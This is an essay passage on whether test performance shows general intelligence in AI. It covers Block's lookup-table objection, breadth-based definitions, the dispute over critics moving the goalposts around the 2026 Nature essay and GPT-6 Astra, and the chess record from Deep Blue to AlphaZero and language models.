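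The size argument doesn't apply to a published list of questions, because a system can pass by storing a list of answers. It also assumes that the system gets no outside answers during the test. Block describes a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once, with white against one and black against the other, and copies each grandmaster's moves in his game against the other. He seems to play brilliantly but needs to know almost no chess, and the trick works no matter how many possible games there are.

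Shortcuts can also combine a small table with a few rules. Block mentions ELIZA, a 1960s program of about 200 lines by Joseph Weizenbaum that could briefly fool people by imitating a psychiatrist and reacting to keywords such as "father". He suggests that a program that combined stored conversations with such tricks might do as well in a Turing test as most people, who get bored and lose the thread. McDermott replies that nobody has explained how tricks could shrink the table enough. For example, a program might remember a judge's name instead of storing a separate conversation for every name, but that barely reduces $10^{17{,}500}$. He thinks anyone who shrank the table enough would have to solve serious problems about language and knowledge, and the result would no longer be a trick.

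McDermott's main objection to Block is about where the table comes from. If a huge team of actors wrote every reply, he says, the judge would in effect be talking to the actors after a delay. But a computer could also generate the table from a program that models a person's mind, and McDermott thinks anyone who would call that program intelligent should be willing to call the table intelligent too. Block would disagree about the table, but whether actors or a program produced it, someone or something had to be able to give good replies to every question.

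### When one general method is cheaper

To exclude specialized programs too, defenders of breadth need to compare costs. Suppose a builder wants a system that can do $N$ kinds of task. A special solver costs $c$ for each kind. A general method costs $G$ once, and then a smaller amount $g$ for each kind, perhaps for instructions and a few examples. Leaving out the cost of recognizing which task is which, the general method is cheaper when

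$$G + Ng < Nc, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad N > \frac{G}{c-g}$$

One way to compare solvers is by description length, the number of bits needed to write a program down in a language fixed beforehand. The table uses invented figures of a million bits for each special solver and 990 million for the general method, plus 10,000 for each kind of task it handles.

| Kinds of task | Special solvers | One general method |
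|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 million bits | 990.5 million bits |
| 1,000 | 1 billion bits | 1 billion bits |
| 10,000 | 10 billion bits | 1.09 billion bits |

On this view, a suite defeats shortcuts when its tasks are so varied that building one general method takes less work than building many special ones. A builder who wants to save effort will write fifty solvers for fifty kinds of task but will look for a general method when there are ten thousand, so a system that passes the larger suite is more likely to have one. Statistical learning theory gives a related mathematical bound on how badly a short program that has answered many questions correctly is likely to do on new questions from the same source.

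A developer with enough money could still choose the expensive route. One remedy is to limit the size of the systems tested. McDermott reports that David Dowe and Alan Hajek proposed something similar for the Turing test in the 1990s, requiring the program to be reasonably small so that it has to compress information about the world instead of storing it. A limit of 2 billion bits would exclude the ten thousand special solvers in the table but not the general method.

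The break-even number is only as reliable as the bit counts used to calculate it, and nobody has measured those for a system with general intelligence. The counts can also change. If better tools cut the size of a special solver from a million bits to 100,000, the break-even point in the example rises from 1,000 kinds of task to 11,000. For systems that learn, the important quantity may be the labour of collecting training data, and Chollet's objection to widening a suite is strongest where little labour is needed. A defender of breadth could answer that any tool able to produce solvers for ten thousand very different tasks would itself be general. That may be right, but if the developers use the tool before the test and leave it out of the system being tested, that system may still be narrow.

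There are also many methods between a set of separate solvers and general intelligence. Solvers can share parts, so the shortest program for a suite uses whatever its tasks have in common. Column addition answers every question in Levesque's test, so the short program for it can add in general but do nothing else. Ten thousand written exam questions might similarly favour a program that reads well, knows a lot and can apply a few dozen methods, but cannot plan a project over several months. That program would be much more than a set of shortcuts, and its success would be good evidence of wide ability, but only on tasks like those in the suite. A conclusion about long projects would need a suite that included some.

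### Breadth as the meaning of generality

For some researchers, doing well at a wide range of tasks is what generality *is*, rather than a sign of something else. Legg and Hutter turned their definition of intelligence, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, into a formula:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent under evaluation, and $E$ is the set of computable environments, those that a computer program could simulate. An environment gives the agent observations and rewards in response to its actions. $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is the total reward the agent can expect in environment $\mu$, on a scale from 0 to 1. $K(\mu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates $\mu$. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so simpler environments count for more. An environment with a 10-bit program has a weight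 of about one thousandth, and one with a 20-bit program about one millionth.

No finite suite equals this measure, because $E$ is infinite and an agent could do perfectly in any finite selection of environments and fail in all the others. Like Chollet's formula, the measure also cannot be computed exactly, but a finite suite could approximate it. The weights add up to no more than 1, so for any margin of error, some finite set of environments carries all but that much of the total weight. But there are about $10^{30}$ strings of 100 bits, and although many of them describe no environment, a suite of every environment with a description of up to 100 bits might still be enormous. Writing a separate solver for each one would be hopeless, so the argument from breadth applies here too.

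The weights also depend on the language used to write the descriptions, so someone could choose a language that gives a favourite environment a very short description and therefore a large weight. Switching languages changes the length of any description by at most a fixed number of bits. That matters less for long descriptions than for short ones, but the short ones have most of the total weight.

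Legg and Hutter's formula has no term for prior knowledge or experience. Two agents that perform equally well in every environment get the same score, even if one learned all its skills and the other got them from its designers. Chollet's formula would rate the first far higher. By Legg and Hutter's definition, a program with a separate solver for each task would be highly intelligent if it had enough solvers, and the only objection is that nobody could write enough of them.

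*A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, offers a finite test of breadth. It defines AGI as an AI that can match or exceed a well-educated adult in the range and level of its cognitive abilities. To make this testable, it uses the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human abilities that psychologists developed from the way people's scores on different tests correlate. There are ten domains, each worth 10% of the total:

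- general knowledge
- reading and writing
- mathematics
- reasoning about unfamiliar problems on the spot
- working memory
- storing new long-term memories
- retrieving long-term memories
- visual processing
- auditory processing
- speed

GPT-4 scored 27% in the paper, and GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model in 2025, scored a little under 60%. With the ten scores weighted equally, a system that could store no new long-term memories but was perfect at everything else would score 90%. It wouldn't meet the definition, which is a reason to look at each score as well as the total.

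Ten domains is a small number, and a developer could connect a speech recognizer, an image classifier and an equation solver without making anything general. The argument from breadth therefore has to rely on variety *within* the domains, where there are many ways to test, for example, general knowledge or reasoning about an unfamiliar problem. Hendrycks and colleagues seem to accept this, because they distinguish solving a task from solving a particular dataset, and advise testers to guard against contamination by rewording questions or using similar but different ones. Their battery is a list of abilities for which testers can keep writing new questions, so memorizing the old answers would not be enough to pass it. It leaves out physical skills such as driving, so even a perfect score would support a claim only about cognitive abilities.

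## The case that critics change the standard once a machine meets it

Chollet and the defenders of breadth disagree about how strongly a pass indicates general intelligence, but both assume that the standard stays the same. A third camp says critics change the standard once a machine meets it. If that is right, no machine could ever satisfy the critics, and their high estimates of how often narrow systems pass are excuses invented after a machine has passed.

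### Where the AI effect comes from

People who write about the AI effect usually cite Pamela McCorduck, Larry Tesler and Rodney Brooks, whose remarks don't all make the same claim.

In *Machines Who Think*, her history of AI, McCorduck observed that once a program solves a problem, people stop treating the solution as evidence of intelligence. She also called it an "odd paradox" that other fields absorb the programs that work, leaving AI researchers with the unsolved problems. Reading printed text, for example, was once a central problem in AI and is now considered ordinary engineering.

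Tesler, a computer scientist who worked on early text editors, usually gets credit for the saying that AI is whatever hasn't been done yet. In *CV*, a page on his website, he says his actual remark, made in about 1970, was "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet". The common version could be only about the name of a research field. Tesler's version is about people who define humanity partly by an intelligence they think only humans have, and who therefore conclude that whatever a machine or an animal can do must not be intelligence. The correction relies on his memory, but his explanation fits his wording much better than it fits the common version.

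Brooks, a roboticist, said in a 2002 *Wired* article by Jennifer Kahn that once people understand how a system works, they regard it as just computation. This reaction can be reasonable, because finding out how a program works may show that it is narrow. Someone who learns that a chatbot takes its replies from a stored list should think less of it. But "it's just computation" isn't by itself a reason to think less of a system, since explaining how a person's brain adds numbers wouldn't show that the person can't add.

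Of the three, only Tesler clearly accuses people of having made up their minds beforehand.

Today this complaint is often aimed at the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus. According to *Gary Marcus now saying AI can't do things it can already do*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Marcus published a set of easy problems in January 2020 that OpenAI's language model GPT-2 got wrong, and took its failures as a sign that it was time to consider different approaches. GPT-3 solved most of them. He then listed 15 problems that GPT-3 couldn't solve, and GPT-4 solved most of those.

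A defender of Marcus can reply that his problems were only samples of the kinds of reasoning he expected to stay hard for language models, such as reasoning about physical objects or other people. A later model might solve the published problems but fail on new ones of the same kind. This is a good reply if the later model does fail on new problems, but otherwise Marcus's prediction was wrong.

### The essay in *Nature*

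Eddy Keming Chen, a philosopher at the University of California San Diego, and three colleagues made the fullest recent case against the critics in an essay that *Nature* published in February 2026. They conclude that by reasonable standards today's large language models already have general intelligence. Erika Johnson, writing for the university, lists four things that in their view general intelligence does not require:

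- perfection, since people make mistakes even in their own specialisms;
- mastery of every cognitive task, since nobody has that;
- a humanlike way of working;
- abilities beyond those of people.

Chen and colleagues say general intelligence requires "sufficient breadth and depth of cognitive abilities", a phrase Salvaggio (2026) quotes from their essay in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*. Breadth means ability in several domains, such as mathematics, language, science and practical reasoning, and depth means strong performance in them. They say no exact threshold exists, but clear cases show roughly how much is sufficient, since people have general intelligence and a pocket calculator doesn't.

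Chen and colleagues sort the evidence for general intelligence into three levels. The Turing-test level is basic literacy and adequate conversation. The expert level includes gold medals in academic olympiads, solutions to PhD-level problems in several fields, and competent practical and creative reasoning. The superhuman level is revolutionary scientific discovery, which very few people achieve. Chen and colleagues argue that leading models have reached the first two levels, and that we credit individual people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence.

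Their main principle is that we should judge machines as we judge each other. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on a philosophy news site, quotes their point that we don't look inside other people's heads to check that they understand. We infer it from how they behave, talk and solve problems. Most of the essay's answers to objections apply this principle:

| Objection to language models | Answer by Chen and colleagues |
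|---|---|
| They confidently state falsehoods. | People have false memories and biases, and often assert them confidently. |
| They have no body. | People would call an alien who communicated only by radio intelligent. Stephen Hawking worked almost entirely through text and synthesized speech. |
| They don't set their own goals. | An oracle that answered accurately, but only when asked, would still be intelligent. |
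| They need far more data than a child. | A chess master who took ten years to reach that level is as good as one who took a year. |
| They have no model of the physical world. | Having one only requires the ability to say what would happen if things were different. |

Chen and colleagues differ from Chollet in their answer about the chess masters. The two masters are equally good at chess, but Chollet measures how efficiently a system acquires skills, and by that measure the one-year master did better. Chollet published this measure in 2019, so he can't have devised it to exclude the models of 2026. The same disagreement appears in Musser's article, where Joscha Bach, an early user of the term AGI, says a truly intelligent system shouldn't need to take in the entire internet.

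Chen and colleagues' answer about bodies has a different problem. Daniel Story, commenting on Daily Nous, pointed out that their essay starts from a common definition of AGI as a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a person can do. Some of those tasks involve controlling a body. An alien that communicates by radio could be very intelligent and still not meet this definition, so they have to narrow it to reach their conclusion. Narrowing it may be sensible, since we don't think paralysed people are less intelligent, but it changes the standard.

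Their answer about falsehoods also overlooks another commenter's point that a philosophy professor can say roughly which of her answers are unreliable, whereas a language model's errors are hard to predict. We do expect human experts to know roughly where they are unreliable.

The philosopher Tim Maudlin rejected the principle itself. He wrote that a shopper can recognize fruit at a glance but shouldn't trust a glance if many people have been working hard to make things that look like fruit. Similarly, knowing that a person produced an answer without a phone to look it up on is relevant evidence that intelligence produced it, so it shouldn't be ignored. This is close to Chollet's reason for trusting a high score more when it comes from a person. It justifies asking for more evidence from a machine, but not refusing all evidence. When another commenter asked whether any performance could persuade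 him by itself, Maudlin said no, because of the lookup table. He added that language models prove an unintelligent system can give mostly good answers without being larger than the universe. That assumes language models are unintelligent, which Chen and colleagues deny.

Salvaggio also argues that it is circular to treat humanlike text as evidence of a mind, because engineers optimize language models to produce it. This objection is strong against evidence from the Turing test. Johnson reports that judges in a 2025 test took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time, much more often than they did actual humans, which suggests that the judges were responding to something other than humanness. The objection is weaker against evidence from mathematics, because a proof can be checked for correctness however humanlike it looks, and Salvaggio himself accepts that code either runs or doesn't.

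### The reply from Marcus and his colleagues

In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, the longer version of their reply in *Nature*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus accuse Chen and colleagues of changing the standard themselves. They say that AGI originally meant robust, flexible ability across many environments, including transfer to new situations, and that its meaning has drifted towards high scores on tests. They conclude that the original standard still applies and that no system has met it.

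Critics give several reasons why high benchmark scores don't show flexibility. One is that developers increasingly train models on benchmarks, or on artificial data that closely resembles them. These models do well on the test but worse in real settings that differ from it only slightly. Critics also cite medical studies in which models kept answering accurately when key information was missing, but became unstable after small changes to the questions. Answering accurately without that information is a sign of a shortcut, since a doctor who needed an X-ray to make a diagnosis couldn't make it without one.

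Another reason is that the same behaviour can come from different processes. In a 1964 experiment, pigeons learned to pick out photographs with people in them, including ones they had never seen, without anything like human reasoning. Quattrociocchi and colleagues also describe a study that compared how people and language models rate the reliability of news sources. The ratings often agreed, but where the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while the models gave confident answers.

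The news study is the better evidence of the two. A pigeon that can sort photographs can't do much else that people do, so it shows only how little a single task proves. The news study found a failing that matters in practice, because knowing when to withhold judgement is part of judging well. Still, Chen and colleagues could answer that plenty of people are overconfident, and that working differently from people was never a disqualification.

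Quattrociocchi and colleagues also cite, as evidence against general intelligence, an estimate that AI will raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years. This is weak evidence because productivity also depends on how fast firms adopt a technology, and some of the workplace studies they cite date from 2023, several generations of models ago.

Chen and colleagues don't seem to have published a reply. The two sides agree about most of the scores but disagree about what a narrow system could have scored. The olympiad medals show why this is hard to settle. Organizers write new problems each year, so a medal can't come from a stored list of answers. But the problems are of a familiar kind, with decades of published examples, so a medal may show only what Chollet calls local generalization. Whether the medals are convincing evidence of flexibility depends on whether flexibility means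 coping with new *kinds* of problem or just with new problems.

AGI also probably never had a single original meaning. Musser writes that by some older definitions AGI arrived several years ago, while by others today's systems still lack essential faculties. According to Agüera y Arcas, many people now use "AGI" to mean superhuman intelligence, a higher standard than the one he had in mind.

### "Welcome to the AGI era"

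On 3 September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Its president, Greg Brockman, ended a press briefing with the words "Welcome to the AGI era". Fried (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, reports that Brockman personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, quotes a fuller account from *The New Stack*, in which Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing". When a reporter asked whether this was a formal declaration, he said the term was no longer a trigger in a contract, as it had been in an earlier agreement with Microsoft, and described it as a "mission concept or spiritual concept".

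OpenAI's charter sets a more definite standard, defining AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* notes that the company did not formally claim in its launch materials to have met this standard. OpenAI reported a score of 41.4% on AutomationBench, which tests whether a model can automate office work that takes several steps. The score doesn't compare Astra with people, and it gives little reason to think that Astra outperforms them at most paid work. Brockman's looser description of AGI made the claim easier to defend but much harder to test.

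Many specialists were sceptical. Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) reports that Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales was confident that people would find trivial things an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney said the public evidence couldn't establish AGI, because there is no stable definition or measure to judge it against. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term". ARC Prize had already said, when it launched ARC-AGI-3, that saturating the benchmark would not prove AGI.

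Others questioned the scores. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that OpenAI gave Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score as 98.6% in a draft sent to journalists and 99.9% on the published page. OpenAI also changed Astra's reported rate of false statements from 4.2% to 2.0% and then back. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, blamed "benchmaxxing", in which developers rerun a test with slightly different prompts, software or computing power until they get the highest score. The change from 98.6% to 99.9% makes little difference to whether Astra is general, but the episode shows that people who claim success, like their critics, can change things after the result.

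### Chollet's answer

In his 2019 paper, Chollet says that people who accuse critics of moving the goalposts confuse the engineers' intelligence with the program's. An observer who sees a machine play a game well is right to think that intelligence was involved. Critics who then say the program isn't intelligent seem to be withdrawing credit, but on Chollet's account they are only denying that the intelligence belonged to the program.

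Crediting the programmers works very well when they understood the solution, but it is less clear how this applies to language models. Leon Bergen, who wrote the *Nature* essay with Chen and Mikhail Belkin, told Johnson that nobody has a detailed account of how the models' abilities emerged. If the engineers can't explain how a model solves a problem, and couldn't solve it themselves, it is odd to credit them with the solution. A commenter on Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026), a philosophy blog post about the essay, instead credits the people whose writing the software combines. That is right when the model repeats a solution somebody wrote down, but when it combines methods from several books to solve a problem found in none of them, the books' authors deserve about as much credit as a student's teachers do.

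### Three ways to move the goalposts

Suppose someone accepts the premise that no system masters a certain suite unless it is generally intelligent, and a machine then masters the suite. There are three ways to avoid the conclusion:

- *Prejudiced denial.* They keep the premise and the meaning of the words, but still deny that the system has the ability, because it is a machine.
- *Withdrawing a prediction.* They give up the premise, because they now think a narrow system could master the suite.
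- *Changing the definition.* They decide that "general intelligence" should mean something more, or less, than it did.

Denying a machine's intelligence out of prejudice is always a mistake, but critics often have to withdraw a prediction because of the evidence. Many people once predicted that a machine would need general ability to play chess well, and programs that could do nothing but play chess proved them wrong. A critic who learns that narrow systems pass a test more often than expected should become less confident that a system that passes it is general, even though its score hasn't changed.

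But a critic who has withdrawn five predictions that a task needs general ability has a poor record of guessing which tasks do, and should be less confident about the sixth. If a separate narrow program did each of the five tasks, that explains why no single task was good evidence of general ability. It doesn't explain how one system could do all five, so the critic needs another explanation for that, such as the system containing a separate solver for each task.

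Changing a definition is legitimate if people do it openly and then reassess earlier claims. Otherwise two people may appear to disagree about a machine when they only define a word differently. A change can also lower the standard. Musser observes that the field used to redraw the boundary between people and machines with each advance to keep the two distinct, while the leading AI companies are now trying to remove it.

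### Telling them apart

Different critics may hold different standards, so anyone who accuses them of changing the standard should first check whether the same people held both the old one and the new one. Block published his objection to the Turing test in 1981, long before any language model passed a version of it, so repeating it now is not in itself a change of standard. But someone who called the Turing test decisive for years and took up Block's objection only after a machine passed should explain why they changed their mind.

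It also helps to ask whether anyone wrote the standard down before the result, and whether we would hold a person to it. *On Progress Toward AGI*, a thread on Physics Forums, quotes a list of tasks for AI that Marcus and Miles Brundage published in December 2024, including writing Oscar-calibre screenplays and making Nobel-calibre discoveries with little or no human help. Nobody can accuse them of inventing the list after a later success. But as a definition of general intelligence, it would exclude nearly everyone alive, as a participant in the thread more or less pointed out.

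| Standard | Written down before the 2026 claims? | Do we hold people to it? |
|---|---|---|
| Learning new skills efficiently (Chollet) | Yes, in 2019 | Partly. We admire fast learners, but don't mark experts down for years of study. |
| Nobel-calibre discoveries (Marcus and Brundage) | Yes, in 2024 | No |
| Outperforming people at most paid work (OpenAI's charter) | Yes | No. Nobody could do this alone. |
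| Solving problems without having seen the answers | Yes, in the rules of ordinary exams | Yes |

Asking whether we would hold a person to the same standard is an imperfect test of fairness. We rarely ask whether a person has memorized ten million exam questions, because nobody could. It is still fair to ask this about a machine, because the question follows from a rule we apply to everyone, that answers should be the test-taker's own work. A rule that applied only to machines, or that no evidence could satisfy, would be unfair.

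A revised standard should also make predictions that could turn out false. *Summits and Goalposts*, an essay that predates Astra, borrows this test from the philosopher of science Imre Lakatos. Astronomers who believed that the Earth was the centre of the universe kept adding small circles to the planets' orbits to fit what they saw, but the additions predicted nothing new. When Uranus strayed from its expected path, astronomers who accepted Newton's theory also added something, an unseen planet, but they calculated where it should be, and Johann Galle found Neptune there. By this test the successive ARC benchmarks are legitimate, because each one specifies the abilities it tests and gives machines a new chance to succeed. However, ARC's designers know what current systems do badly, so a low score on a new version is less informative than it seems. Saying that a model "doesn't really understand",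 without saying what it would fail to do as a result, is more like adding circles to the orbits, because it makes no prediction that could be checked.

People who say that general intelligence has arrived should also make a testable prediction. Chen and colleagues treat the stochastic-parrot objection, that language models only recombine patterns from their training text, as a claim that the models must fail on truly new problems. That prediction could turn out false. The claim that the models are generally intelligent should predict that they will mostly succeed on such problems. Brockman's "spiritual concept" doesn't predict either outcome.

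## Does a hard task require general ability? The evidence from chess

From the 1950s to the 1970s, many researchers thought that a machine could master chess only if it had something like a human mind. Several wrote down what they expected, and some commented again when a machine reached the top level of play. Chess is therefore a good test of whether experts can tell which tasks need general ability.

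### What people expected

Newell, Shaw and Simon (1958), in *Chess-Playing Programs and the Problem of Complexity*, wrote that anyone who devised a successful chess machine "would seem to have penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". They were early AI researchers who wrote chess programs, and they expected quick progress. According to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Herbert Simon*, Simon forecast in 1957 that a computer would be world champion within ten years, but it took forty.

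In 1973 Allen Newell listed the abilities psychologists had found in human chess players. The list, which Chollet quotes, includes reasoning, search, complex uses of perception and memory, planning, evaluation, redefining the situation, and several kinds of learning. It was well supported as a description of people. It applies to chess-playing machines only if chess requires these abilities, and studies of human players couldn't show that, because every player studied had them.

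In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter predicted that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have general intelligence. Davis quotes the passage in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*. Hofstadter wrote that such programs would be as temperamental as people, and that one might turn down a game with "I'm bored with chess. Let's talk about poetry." He called this a speculation and said that his opinions might change, but the prediction was clear, and a program that could beat anyone at chess and do nothing else would refute it.

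### How Deep Blue won

In May 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, the reigning world champion, 3½–2½ in a six-game match. Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001), in *Deep Blue*, attribute the win to factors including chess chips, a highly parallel computer, a complex evaluation function and a database of grandmaster games. These all served one basic procedure, game-tree search.

A program that searches a game tree generates every legal move in the current position, then every reply to each, and so on. A move by one side is called a ply. When the program reaches its depth limit, an evaluation function $e$ gives each final position a number, which is higher the better the program stands. The program then works backwards, assuming that each side picks its best move:

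$$V(s) = \begin{cases} e(s) & \text{at the depth limit} \\ \max_m V(s_m) & \text{if the program is to move} \\ \min_m V(s_m) & \text{if the opponent is to move} \end{cases}$$

Here $V(s)$ is the value of position $s$, and $s_m$ is the position that follows from it after move $m$.

The search tree grows very fast with depth. With about 35 legal moves in a typical position, a search of 12 plies has $35^{12}$, or about $3.4 \times 10^{18}$, final positions. Deep Blue examined 126 million positions a second on average in its longer searches during the match, so it would have needed about 850 years to examine them all.

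A method called alpha-beta pruning removes most of this work without changing the answer. Suppose the program has found that move A keeps the game level, and then finds that the opponent can answer move B by winning the program's queen. It can drop B without examining the other replies, because B is already worse than A. If the program always examines the best moves first, it needs to evaluate only about $2 \times 35^6$ final positions, or 3.7 billion, which would have taken Deep Blue about 30 seconds. No program orders moves perfectly, but in three minutes Deep Blue typically searched about 12 plies ahead on every line, and much further on lines full of checks and captures.

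Most of this speed came from 480 chess chips (Hsu, 1999, *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips*). Feng-hsiung Hsu, who designed them, originally wanted to see what would happen if he made a machine like Belle, a leading chess computer of the early 1980s, about a thousand times faster.

The chips also calculated the evaluation function, which added up the values of about 8,000 features of a position, such as a rook on an open file or an exposed king. The designers wanted to include every feature they could find in chess books, and to add more for every known weakness of chess computers. They set most of the values by hand. Grandmasters working with them prepared an opening book of about 4,000 positions.

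| Part | In the 1997 machine | Use outside chess |
|---|---|---|
| Computers | 30 linked IBM processors | Any computation |
| Search procedure | Alpha-beta with extra depth on forcing lines | Other two-player games, given new rules and a new evaluation function |
| Chips | 480, each examining 2 to 2.5 million positions a second | None, because the circuits generate chess moves |
| Evaluation function | About 8,000 features | None |
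| Openings | About 4,000 chosen positions, plus statistics from 700,000 games | None |
| Endgames | Results for all positions with up to five pieces, and some with six | None, though the same method can solve endings in other games |

The search procedure is the only game-specific part that other programs could reuse, and it can't choose a sensible move without the chess knowledge in the rows below it. Chollet concludes that the researchers had learned how to build a chess program, and that neither this knowledge nor the program could be extended to anything except similar board games.

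### How the forecasters reacted

Hofstadter withdrew his prediction before Deep Blue had won a match. In February 1996 an earlier version won the opening game against Kasparov but lost the match 4–2. The Spokesman-Review quoted Hofstadter's reaction: "I used to think chess required thought. Now, I realize it doesn't." He still considered Kasparov a deep thinker, but he had concluded that a machine could play chess well without deep thought, much as an aircraft flies without flapping its wings.

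Hofstadter hadn't changed his definition of general intelligence, though his response might look like the AI effect. His 1979 forecast had already described a generally intelligent program as one with interests outside chess, and Deep Blue clearly didn't fit that description. He gave up only the claim that no other kind of program could play so well. Davis, a computer scientist at New York University who wrote his review between the two matches, gave checkable reasons for calling the machine narrow. It couldn't answer questions such as what checkmate is or whether a bishop on a black square could ever reach a white one.

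Davis thought the 1996 match had, in a deeper sense, proved Hofstadter right. In Davis's view, Kasparov won because he could step outside the game, work out where the machine was weak and exploit it. Deep Blue's win the following year is a problem for that argument, although Davis had allowed that a later program might win and thought abstraction would still matter far beyond chess.

The preparation for the second match supports his argument in a way he didn't discuss. Campbell and his colleagues added or changed many features of the evaluation function because of problems they had seen in the 1996 games. So it was IBM's engineers, not the machine, who stepped back and found its weaknesses.

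McDermott (1997), in *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?*, admitted he had been wrong to tell his students in 1996 that it would be many years before computers could challenge the best human players. He agreed that Deep Blue was too narrow to be intelligent, but argued that it did think about chess in its own way. In his view, denying this was like denying that an aeroplane flies because it doesn't flap its wings. Hofstadter used the same comparison to argue that the machine played without thinking. Both agreed that it could do only one thing, which is what matters for general intelligence.

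Hofstadter, who had overestimated what chess required, continued to regard the result as unimportant. In a later profile, excerpted in Longreads' *The Man Who Would Teach Machines to Think*, he responds to Deep Blue's good chess with "so what?", because it reveals nothing about how Kasparov sees a chessboard. His objection is about what the machine can teach us about people, so it would apply even to a program that was good at everything. Much later he was less calm about AI. *Douglas Hoftstadter concerned about AI xrisk*, a forum post about the risk that AI could destroy humanity, quotes him as saying that the speed of recent progress had "caught me off guard".

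### Why chess had a shortcut

Deep Blue's success at chess shows that not every task people find intellectually hard requires general ability. Some still might, and the way Deep Blue won suggests which tasks are likely to have a shortcut.

How hard people find a task depends partly on the limits of human minds. Even a strong chess player considers perhaps only a hundred or so positions before making a move, and has to choose them well. Much of what looks like deep thought in chess is a way of coping with this limit. John McCarthy complained in 1997 that machines needed many millions of times as much computing as a human player to play at the same level. This is a fair criticism of the machines' methods, but computing was cheap, so the inefficiency didn't stop Deep Blue from winning.

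Chess also suits a program of this kind unusually well:

- The rules are exact, so the program can work out the result of any move without error.
- Both players see the whole board.
- Nobody disputes who has won.
- A typical position has few enough legal moves for a deep search.

The last condition fails even for some other board games. The Chessprogramming wiki quotes McCarthy's remark that chess programs rely on the limited branching of the tree of moves. In Go, a player often has about 250 legal moves. Looking four plies ahead gives about 1.5 million final positions in chess and 3.9 billion in Go. Evaluation functions are also much harder to write for Go. In 1997, when Deep Blue beat Kasparov, Go programs still lost to ordinary club players. If Go had been the standard test, the same engineering would have failed, and experts who said that the game needed something more than fast search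 would have seemed right until 2016, when DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol.

Driving and managing a project meet hardly any of the conditions that chess does. No list of rules gives the consequences of every action, and much of the relevant information is hidden. Chess is therefore weak evidence that such tasks can be done without general ability, but much better evidence that a task's difficulty for people is a poor guide to whether a narrow program can do it.

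A special solver was also easier to build, since there was only one task to automate. Deep Blue and its predecessors took a small team about twelve years, while nobody in 1997 could have built a general system, whatever the budget. Making a single task harder doesn't favour a general system the way adding more tasks does.

### One learning method, three networks

Deep Blue's chess knowledge came from people. In 2017 David Silver and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published AlphaZero, a program that learned chess, shogi (a Japanese relative of chess) and Go with no human games or advice about strategy. It used a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on many numerical parameters that training adjusts. For each position, the network estimated how promising each move was and how the game would end. Training repeated four steps:

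1. The program used the network's estimates to guide a search of possible continuations.
2. It chose a move from the search results and played on against itself until the game ended.
3. It recorded how much attention the search had given to each move, and who won.
4. It adjusted the network to predict both more accurately.

Leaving out a minor term, the adjustment made this quantity smaller:

$$\ell = (z - v)^2 - \sum_m \pi_m \log p_m$$

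Here $z$ is the result of the game, $v$ is the network's forecast of it, $\pi_m$ is the share of the search that went to move $m$, and $p_m$ is the network's own estimate for that move. Nothing in the formula is specific to chess, so the same procedure worked for all three games.

In the first published match, AlphaZero won 28 of 100 games against Stockfish, a leading conventional engine, and drew the rest. It needed to examine only about 80,000 positions a second, against Stockfish's 70 million, because its network judged each position much better. Chess players objected that the conditions had handicapped Stockfish, but AlphaZero also won a later, longer match under fairer conditions.

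The method was much more general than Deep Blue's, but the trained systems were no more general than Deep Blue itself. DeepMind trained a separate network for each game. The chess network had 4,672 outputs, one for each way of describing a chess move, while the shogi network had 11,259, so the chess network had no way to represent most shogi moves. A program that combined the networks to play all three games would be another of Hernández-Orallo's big switches, although one procedure had produced all its solvers.

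Whether AlphaZero counts as general therefore depends on whether one tests the trained chess network or the learning procedure. The network is narrow, but the procedure can acquire new skills, at least within that family of games, if it is given the rules of a new board game and time to train. It learns slowly, though. AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess against itself in training, while a person who played ten games a day for fifty years would play fewer than 200,000.

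Even the learning procedure needed people to supply the rules of each game and decide how to represent its board and moves. Chollet pointed out in 2019 that AlphaZero had no applications outside board games. That has since changed. In 2022 DeepMind turned the search for faster ways to multiply matrices (grids of numbers) into a single-player game, and a program based on AlphaZero found some. But researchers first had to see that the problem could be made into a game, and then train another network to play it.

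### Language models at the chessboard

Large language models are closer to what Hofstadter had in mind, because the same trained system can discuss poetry and play chess. Their makers built them to handle text in general, though the text they learn from includes chess books and records of many games.

Language models were poor chess players until recently. In *LLM CHESS* (2025), Sai Kolasani and colleagues rated models on the Elo scale, where a player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about 91% against them. Only one of the models they tested, OpenAI's o3, beat the average chess.com user's rating of 611.

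Some earlier estimates were much higher. *Causal Masking on Spatial Data* (2025) cites a 2023 figure of about 1750 for GPT-3.5-Turbo. The two figures come from different rating methods, and the way testers present a game also matters. The 2023 test asked the model to continue a written record of moves, a format it had probably seen many times in training. A model can lose most of its apparent skill when testers present the same game in another format, which is a reason to doubt that the skill was general.

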